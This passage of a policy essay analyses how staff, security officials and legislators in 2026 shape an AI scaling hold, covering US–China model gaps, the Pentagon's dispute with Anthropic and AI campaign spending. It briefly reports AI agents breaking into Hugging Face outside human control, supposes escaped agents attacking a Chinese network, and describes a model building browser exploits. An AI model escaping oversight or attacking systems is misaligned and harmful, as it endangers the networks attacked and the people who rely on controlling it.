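Jacob Coxon went much further, announcing his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September and accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

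Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. The value of that equity has not been disclosed, but Anthropic was about to go public, and some expected a valuation near $2 trillion. His sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss the warning as marketing. It also suggests that others who shared his fears may have had a large financial reason to stay quiet. Until the practice came to light in May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms allowed it to cancel the equity of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

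Two senior colleagues backed Coxon publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

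Two days after Coxon's announcement, two more researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke out. The same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, perhaps together with some rivals (金融界's *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (2026)). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September.

The timing suggests that employees influenced Amodei, though Coxon and his colleagues probably affected the date of his essay, and perhaps its urgency, more than his basic view. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, notes that in January Amodei still considered a slowdown essentially impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he signed the employees' letter in July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, and OpenAI had already slowed some of its work in August. Amodei himself gave faster AI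 progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons.

Resignations can also reduce support for restraint inside a company. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers favour a long hold and 15 of them leave in protest. Supporters then fall from 40 per cent of the researchers to 29 per cent, and the company may replace the 15 with people happy to work at full speed. By staying, Hubinger and Marks could still argue internally against a restart.

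### Does caution help a company recruit?

Amodei's "race to the top" argument depends partly on the idea that responsible companies attract better staff. He has heard from many recruits who chose Anthropic for that reason, but he hears much less from people who never applied or who chose a faster-moving company.

Suppose Anthropic makes 1,000 job offers. 600 people accept, 300 of them because of its safety work, and 350 decline because they expect the company to hold back their research. Amodei could truthfully cite the 300 who joined because of the safety work, even though caution lost Anthropic more recruits than it gained.

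Independent evidence is mostly about individuals. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Schulman joined Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment, though he said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work. Leike's move fits Amodei's account better than Schulman's does, and Schulman left Anthropic after about six months. Well-known safety researchers are the people most likely to care about a company's caution, so their choices are a poor guide to what other engineers want.

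If Amodei is right, Anthropic's staff should be unusually ready to object when the company seems reckless. Coxon, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left because he thought Anthropic was not acting responsibly either. A reputation for caution may attract good researchers, but it also attracts people who will press the company to stay cautious.

### When staff can sell their shares

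Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, as OpenAI did in 2023. If a hold on scaling scared off the buyers, employees could have to wait another year to sell. Once a company is listed, employees can sell on any trading day, although they normally have to wait some months after the IPO and must not trade on inside information.

Anthropic's listing in November could therefore make some of its employees more independent. A researcher who has sold enough shares to buy a house and retire can resign on principle, or support a long hold, without giving up much. The same researcher could also leave out of boredom if a hold took away the interesting work.

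A hold is more likely to leave newer staff with shares worth less than when they received them. Suppose an early employee received 10,000 shares worth $5 each, and a recruit receives 10,000 at $106.45, the closing price on 30 November. If a hold cut the price by a quarter, the early employee's shares would still be worth about $800,000, or 16 times their original value, but the recruit would have lost about $266,000. As Anthropic hires more people at high share prices, a larger part of its staff will stand to lose from a hold.

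OpenAI is still private, so its employees depend on arranged share sales, much as they did in 2023. A hold on scaling just before a sale could anger all of them at once, even though they have no public share price to watch from hour to hour.

### Would researchers leave during a hold?

Most of the people whose departures from AI companies made news in 2026 thought the companies were moving too fast. News reports of OpenAI's pause that September did not describe large numbers of researchers leaving because they were impatient to resume training.

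That is weak evidence, because the pause lasted six days. Suppose OpenAI had 500 frontier researchers, 1 per cent of them left in a normal month, and a hold raised this to 3 per cent. Over six days of a hold, about three would leave instead of one, which nobody outside the company would notice. After a year, 347 of the original 500 would remain, compared with 443 without a hold. These figures are invented, but losing nearly 100 extra people could do serious damage.

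OpenAI's slowdown in August also kept researchers away from frontier work only briefly. Nolan reports that on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI described its slower pace, the company began training a model much more powerful than Astra. News reports would also undercount people who leave because they are bored, since they tend to attract less attention than people who resign with a warning about extinction.

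As at the nuclear weapons laboratories in 1958, whether staff stayed would depend largely on how long they expected the halt to last. AI researchers would probably accept a six-week delay if they had useful safety work and a date for the next training run. They would have more reason to leave if that date kept being pushed back while a rival was still training larger models. If the hold covered every American developer, they could not join a domestic rival to keep training larger models, though some could still move abroad.

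## National-security officials and the argument from rivals

Defence and intelligence officials judge a hold mainly by what China would do during it. In the rule C + R > S, they supply much of the evidence for R, the gain a decision-maker fears rivals will make. Some of that evidence is secret, so voters and most legislators cannot check it.

### How a Chinese advance becomes pressure at home

Intelligence analysts usually can't see inside Chinese laboratories, so they have to guess at unreleased work. An analyst who misses a real advance will probably get into more trouble than one who warns of an advance that never comes. This encourages alarming estimates, although agencies have also underestimated rivals, as they did before the first Soviet atomic bomb test in 1949. A general who is asked at a congressional hearing whether China is catching up can hardly rule it out. That answer helps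 justify the next budget request, and companies hoping to win the contracts have a reason to repeat it.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a warning of this kind from the large defence contractor Booz Allen, reports that a leading AI model can now carry out a complete cyberattack on a real network by itself, and urges the United States to "create and sustain cyber overmatch". Booz Allen would gain from more spending on cyber operations, so its report is better evidence of the pressure to resume scaling than of China's progress. Much of what it recommends, such as faster defences and binding deadlines for critical infrastructure, could also be done during a hold on training.

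Press coverage can also change quickly. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent for hacking ability, while the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

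Three weeks later, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, had beaten leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on a test of finding known security flaws. Axios added that Chinese laboratories were "forging ahead" while some American ones slowed their releases. The August story gave readers good reason to oppose a hold, but in October the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its index of hacking ability.

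The charge that a leader is letting the country fall behind can work even when it is false. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence had learned from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles. President Eisenhower had doubted the gap, but he could not publish the secret reconnaissance behind his doubts. A president who defended a hold on AI scaling would have the same difficulty if the best evidence of America's lead was an unreleased model or a spy's report.

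### Would China stop?

The argument against a hold has three premises: China will not stop, the American lead is short, and even a small lead matters.

Chinese developers kept going in 2026, when no one had offered them a deal and American companies hadn't stopped for long either. That is weak evidence of how China would respond to a serious proposal. Z.ai showed some caution with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, it planned to publish the model's weights two weeks after the announcement.

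If Chinese companies advanced mainly by *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), an American hold on releases would soon slow them. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that distillation doesn't explain GLM-5.3. If so, Chinese developers could probably keep advancing for some time without new American models to learn from. They might still slow down as they caught up, because they would have to find out for themselves which methods worked.

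The first premise therefore seems right if the United States begins a hold alone and asks for nothing. It is much less certain if China could get something in return.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most public estimates compare the best closed models, nearly all of them American, with the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. China makes the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough stand-in for the gap between the two countries.

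The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing office, compares American and Chinese models more directly. It scores each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

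On CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were unpublished, so developers could not have trained on those. On an unpublished test of translating programs from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap was smaller on a well-known set of science questions, where they scored 90 and 96 per cent. Officials can cite the two-month figure to raise alarm or the eight-month figure to reassure.

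CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking and found the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it had measured earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's estimates, and the latest is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how long ago a closed model had first reached the best open model's score.

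| Date (2026) | Source | Model | What was compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| 29 May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 on average |
| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Summer | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
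| 16 October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| 3 December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 |

The estimates don't show a clear trend, partly because they measure different things. Even for a single model, the gap depends on the date and the test. By one measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October, and 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed.

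A different index from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, showed an even smaller gap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and was a month old. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the leading closed models, or about three months behind Kimi.

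A lead of three to seven months is a reasonable summary for late 2026. Security officials should probably give more weight to the seven-month figure, since it comes from hacking tests.

### Models that only their developers have seen

These figures compare public models. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap between the best unreleased models could be longer or shorter than the public gap. It matters more to a decision about a hold because companies use their unreleased models for research.

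Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in May and releases it in June. The American company is four months ahead, but the public sees a two-month lead. If the American company had waited until July to release its model for safety reasons, the Chinese company would have appeared to be a month ahead, though the real gap would still have been four months.

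A pause on releases can therefore give its opponents evidence against it. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, so public comparisons over the following months may show China catching up even if Anthropic's researchers are as far ahead as before. The company could respond by letting government testers measure its unreleased models, but the government would then have to persuade people without showing them the results.

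### What a hold would use up

Measure the lead in months of progress at the normal speed. A slowdown then uses up

months of slowdown × (Chinese speed − American speed)

where 1 is normal speed and 0 is a complete stop. If American research stops for six weeks and China carries on as before, the United States loses six weeks of its lead. At half speed for six months it would lose three months. If both countries slowed to half speed, it would lose nothing.

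| American measure, with China at normal speed | Used up | Left of a three-month lead | Left of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stops for six weeks | 1.4 months | 1.6 months | 5.6 months |
| Everything stops for six months | 6 months | None, with China 3 months ahead | 1 month |
| Pretraining waits six weeks while research continues | 2 to 3 days | Almost all of it | Almost all of it |

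The last row uses Lifland's estimate of how long Anthropic's kind of delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, and assumes that the lead would shrink by the same amount. On that estimate, the delay would not threaten national security, but it would do little for safety either. A complete six-month stop would be a gamble, because it would leave the United States barely ahead if its lead is seven months but behind if its lead is three, and the public estimates are too uncertain to tell which is right.

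The table also assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their speed once they had nobody ahead to follow. If they slowed down, the United States would lose less.

### When a small lead matters

Whether a lead of a few months is worth protecting depends on how it would be used. Chris Brose argues that a small lead could grow into a large one if AI soon does most AI research. A lead has a more immediate use in computer security, where defenders can use a better model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a model good enough to find them.

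But a country with the best models can still be attacked with weaker ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 attacked the Firefox web browser. When programmers fix a flaw in Firefox, they publish the change before it reaches users. GLM-5.3 used these changes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. By Epoch's measure, GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the best models, and anyone could download it.

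Faster updates would have protected those users, which faster training in California would not have done. A hold that let defenders keep using the best existing models would preserve most of the lead's defensive value for a while. If it also restricted the use of those models inside companies, defenders could lose months they needed.

### How Washington can push a company

The simplest tool is money. A defence department can offer a large contract for a more capable model, or give the work to a competitor if a company slows down. But the sums are small for the biggest developers. Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth $200 million, about 0.3 per cent of the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

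Blacklisting reaches further because it also affects what other companies buy. When the government bars a product from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, a contractor may find it simpler to drop the product entirely than to keep two sets of tools. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

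The government also has emergency production powers. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets a president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The first Trump administration used it in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors. The act could plausibly give the government priority access to a company's computing power, or to a model the company already sells.

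An order to train a better model would be harder to defend. The regulations generally let a company refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, and an untrained model is hard to describe as something it already supplies. A president could still issue one, and a company might cooperate rather than spend a year in court.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, shows how far officials may go, although it concerned the use of existing models rather than scaling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events as the appeals court described them. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

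In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

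Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which relied on a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

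The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the range of activities that count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive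 in three major cases since 2018.

If the ruling stands, an official could try to apply the same reasoning to a hold, arguing that a supplier is a risk if it suspends a model in the middle of a military project or refuses to provide its newest one. No court has ruled on that, and delaying a product differs from restricting how the military may use it.

Blacklisting would also be an odd way to get better models, since officials would lose the supplier's existing ones. It works mainly as a threat, but Anthropic kept its limits anyway, and its sales kept growing rapidly. A smaller company that depended on defence work would have found it much harder to refuse.

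### Security reasons to slow down

Holding back can also protect a lead. The Joint Chiefs argued in 1961 that a pause helped a rival that might be cheating. But a rival can also gain from America's haste, since a thief who copied the weights of the best American model would have its abilities without years of research. Anthropic's stated reasons for delaying its next model included better protection of its weights.

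A rough calculation shows when such a delay is worthwhile. Suppose that a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead. Stopping everything for six weeks to improve security uses up 1.4 months of that lead, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points, which would be hard to achieve in six weeks. But delaying only pretraining uses up two or three days, so a reduction of little more than one percentage point is enough. The calculation leaves out the harm that a rival or a criminal could do with the stolen model.

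Losing control of an AI system is also a security risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were American, and no foreign enemy directed them. Booz Allen cites the attack as a reason to speed up work on AI for offence and defence, while Amodei cites it as a reason to slow the growth of AI capability. A government could do both by funding defence while holding back the training of models that would be harder to control.

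Defenders may need the time anyway. People in the industry spoke of "Black October" after a series of critical software flaws was disclosed in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities and cites a report that emergency cyber teams were under strain. Better models help these teams find flaws, but people still have to install the repairs in hospitals, banks and power stations, and a new model doesn't by itself speed up that work.

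### Officials who favour restraint

Several people who once ran American security policy share these worries. In October 2025 Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This goes well beyond anything the leading AI companies have proposed.

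Mullen and Rice had both left government, and former officials can say such things more easily. Those still in office, such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, have mostly asked for accountability and safeguards that need not delay anything. David Sacks did invite Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back, but only as a voluntary step.

Officials who doubt the case for speed may also be arguing in private, as Jerome Wiesner did in 1961. His memoranda became public only decades later, so the lack of prominent dissenters in 2026 is weak evidence that security officials agree with one another.

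### Export controls and a hotline

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Chinese companies can design good models without these chips, but they have less computing power for training, experiments and serving customers. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

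The controls can let American developers slow down while losing less of their lead over China. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that American developers work at 60 per cent of normal speed for six months. If China keeps to normal speed, the United States loses 2.4 months of its lead. If a shortage of chips holds China to 80 per cent, the United States loses 1.2 months. But the controls also encourage smuggling, give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and make it easier for Chinese officials to believe that American talk of safety is a cover for containment.

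Amodei nevertheless wants the United States to keep the controls while it seeks an understanding with China on AI safety. The two governments have made some progress towards one. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline on which the two governments could report AI incidents, and encouraged further cooperation.

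A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, though it wouldn't limit what either country builds. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone in Washington could quickly tell them what had happened. Regular reports of incidents would also give each government some idea of how seriously the other took the danger, which would help in judging whether China would ever agree to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August.

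## Legislators, campaign money and elections

Congress can end a hold by changing the law or refusing to fund its enforcement. It can also impose a hold that no chief executive would choose. Its members listen to donors and voters, who wanted different things in 2026. The AI industry's largest campaign network spent tens of millions of dollars supporting light regulation. In November, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers, and several Democrats then called for a pause.

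### How politics could end a hold

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legal hold costs each of five AI companies $10 billion and is worth $400 to each of 250 million American adults. The public's total gain is $100 billion, twice the companies' total loss. Suppose also that every $50 million spent on lobbying moves the chance of ending the hold by one percentage point. A company that spends $50 million can expect to gain $100 million. A citizen who gives $50 to the other side moves the chance by a millionth of a percentage point and can expect to gain far less than a cent.

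This argument implies that the companies would gradually weaken a hold, probably through exemptions and narrow definitions that few voters notice. But Olson's logic works best when an industry agrees on what it wants, and AI companies don't. The same logic can also favour restraint, because people who live next to a planned data centre are a small group with a lot at stake, and they have organised very effectively.

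Voters tend to judge a government by the economy in the few months before an election. If each quarter counts 80 per cent as much as the one after it, growth lost just before an election hurts a president's party about five times as much as growth lost seven quarters earlier. A leader would therefore accept the lost growth from a hold more readily in early 2027 than in the autumn of 2028. The end of the offshore drilling ban in 2008, five weeks before an election, fits this pattern.

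A new president can also easily reverse any policy that rests on executive action alone. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of very powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress, and companies no longer had to follow requirements they had complied with for more than a year. A hold imposed by executive order could end as abruptly in January 2029, as the French moratorium on nuclear tests did within weeks of Jacques Chirac becoming president in 1995. The next president could also use an order to tighten the rules, within the powers that existing laws provide.

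### Attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call *preemption*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

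Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left the preemption language out of the annual defence bill. In December, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. Six months later, states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway (ABC News, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

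By 2026 supporters of preemption were offering more in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

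In little more than a year, the proposed override shrank from ten years to three in one draft, and in another it came with a power to stop releases. From Olson's argument, one would expect the industry to win more easily. The Senate vote of 2025 suggests that money has less effect when governors, parents' groups and musicians are all watching. It may have more effect on the details of a long bill, such as which models count as unsafe and who decides.

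No state law in force imposes a hold. California's 2025 law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but lets them continue training. A state could go further, and California has unusual power to do so because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. Federal preemption would prevent that. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could still impose stricter rules in most areas (Lotz).

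### Who paid for the campaigns

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules instead of state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. On 30 November, Brockman and Sam Altman signed *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's post calling for shared limits. So either Brockman's views had changed or he thought limits agreed among companies were compatible with light regulation.

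Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Amodei himself gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be used for elections. That gift may still help fund campaigns indirectly, because paying for a group's other work can free its remaining donations for elections.

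Sledge used Federal Election Commission records to trace the spending and found that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's law on frontier AI. Bores was running for Congress in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future attacked him, Public First supported him, and he came second. Leading the Future had kept a prominent opponent out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

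Punishing one candidate is meant to frighten others. The crypto industry had shown in 2024 how a large campaign fund could do this. A legislator who expects a $10 million campaign against them may drop a bill before anyone spends the money. This effect would not appear in election results, so they understate whatever influence the networks had.

After the New York race, the AI groups became more cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They preferred safe seats, where a donation could not change the result but might earn a future member's gratitude.

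The table shows some of the races in which AI money was prominent. Most of the figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
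| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
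| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |

In South Carolina the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". But every Republican in the table lost, including the one Public First had supported, and so did Republicans who received no AI money. The national swing to the Democrats explains most of these results. They are good evidence that the industry's money could not overcome an unfavourable year, but not that the money drove voters away.

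The sums were also fairly small. According to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats, about 2 per cent of the $3.69 billion that outside groups of all kinds spent on the year's congressional races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that crypto accounted for $170 million of the often-quoted $250 million total for crypto and AI together. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, and its donors could easily replace what it had spent. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

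### The midterms and the backlash against data centres

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1932.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the 2026 midterm results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping several Democrats. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely a campaign's headline issue. Both can be right, since anger over a data centre can decide a close local race without dominating the national news.

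On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This is unusually direct evidence of voters' views, but places that hold such votes tend to have strong opposition already. The measures concerned buildings, water and electricity, not the training, internal use or release of models. If enough towns refused data centres, developers would eventually have less computing power for training, unless they built elsewhere.

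Local opposition can therefore slow scaling even when nobody has voted on AI safety. It could also disappear for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer that paid for its own power station and gave residents a discount on their bills might win over a town that had feared higher prices, but this would not address concerns about human extinction.

### What Democrats proposed afterwards

Democratic senators began competing over AI within days, partly because they had to choose a leader. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on 12 November that he would challenge Chuck Schumer for the post of majority leader. A week later, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men, asking for a plan to be ready on the first day of the new Congress and suggesting that senators "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also proposed a special committee on AI.

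Van Hollen replied with a plan that went further. It would prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control, require shutdown mechanisms and independent evaluation, and hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation that would address serious risks "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation", a promise Schumer could keep without slowing AI development.

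On 24 November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately. Mills (2026) collected these reactions in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* and noted that the issue was gaining ground among Democrats ahead of the 2028 presidential election.

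| Proposal | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | No stop | No stop | Power to block unsafe models |
| Sanders's bill, September | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hickenlooper's letter, November | Possible ban on recursive self-improvement | Possible ban on recursive self-improvement | Outside evaluation |
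| Van Hollen's plan, November | Ban on some recursive self-improvement | Ban on some recursive self-improvement | Outside evaluation, liability |
| Slotkin's call, December | Immediate pause for advanced models | Not specified | Not specified |

Sanders's bill would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban on superintelligence might not slow developers at first, because they could keep scaling until they came close to the law's definition of it. A ban on recursive self-improvement would constrain them sooner if it covered what companies already do. AI writes much of the leading companies' code, so Congress would have to decide how much a model could help a human researcher before the work counted as self-improvement. Lobbyists would have a strong interest in that definition, and few voters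 would follow the debate over it.

Elissa Slotkin of Michigan is probably the most significant supporter of a pause, because she is a former CIA analyst and well to the right of Sanders. On 7 December she called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres (Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She also called for a halt to chip sales to China, which offered an answer to the usual objection that China would catch up.

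These proposals also served the senators' ambitions. A candidate for majority leader risks very little by promising to ban recursive self-improvement before anybody has drafted the bill. Of the 56 senators whose positions one tracker had recorded by 23 November, 16 supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen and 31 had not taken a clear position, so most of the party had not committed to the more ambitious agenda.

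### What could become law before 2029

Trump, whose term runs until 20 January 2029, has opposed broad limits on AI. In September, as AI executives asked for regulation, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither he nor Congress was in a hurry to provide it.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of refusing to end debate. If Democrats hold 56 seats, the highest number Hickenlooper thought possible, they will need four Republican votes to pass an ordinary bill and 11 to override a veto, which takes 67 votes if every senator is present. An override also takes 290 votes in the House. If Democrats had 240 members there, for example, they would need 50 more votes.

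A pause on training would have great difficulty reaching those totals. Republican senators broke with Trump's allies over preemption in 2025 to defend their own states' powers, but they would find it much harder to explain a vote to stop American companies from training models while China continued.

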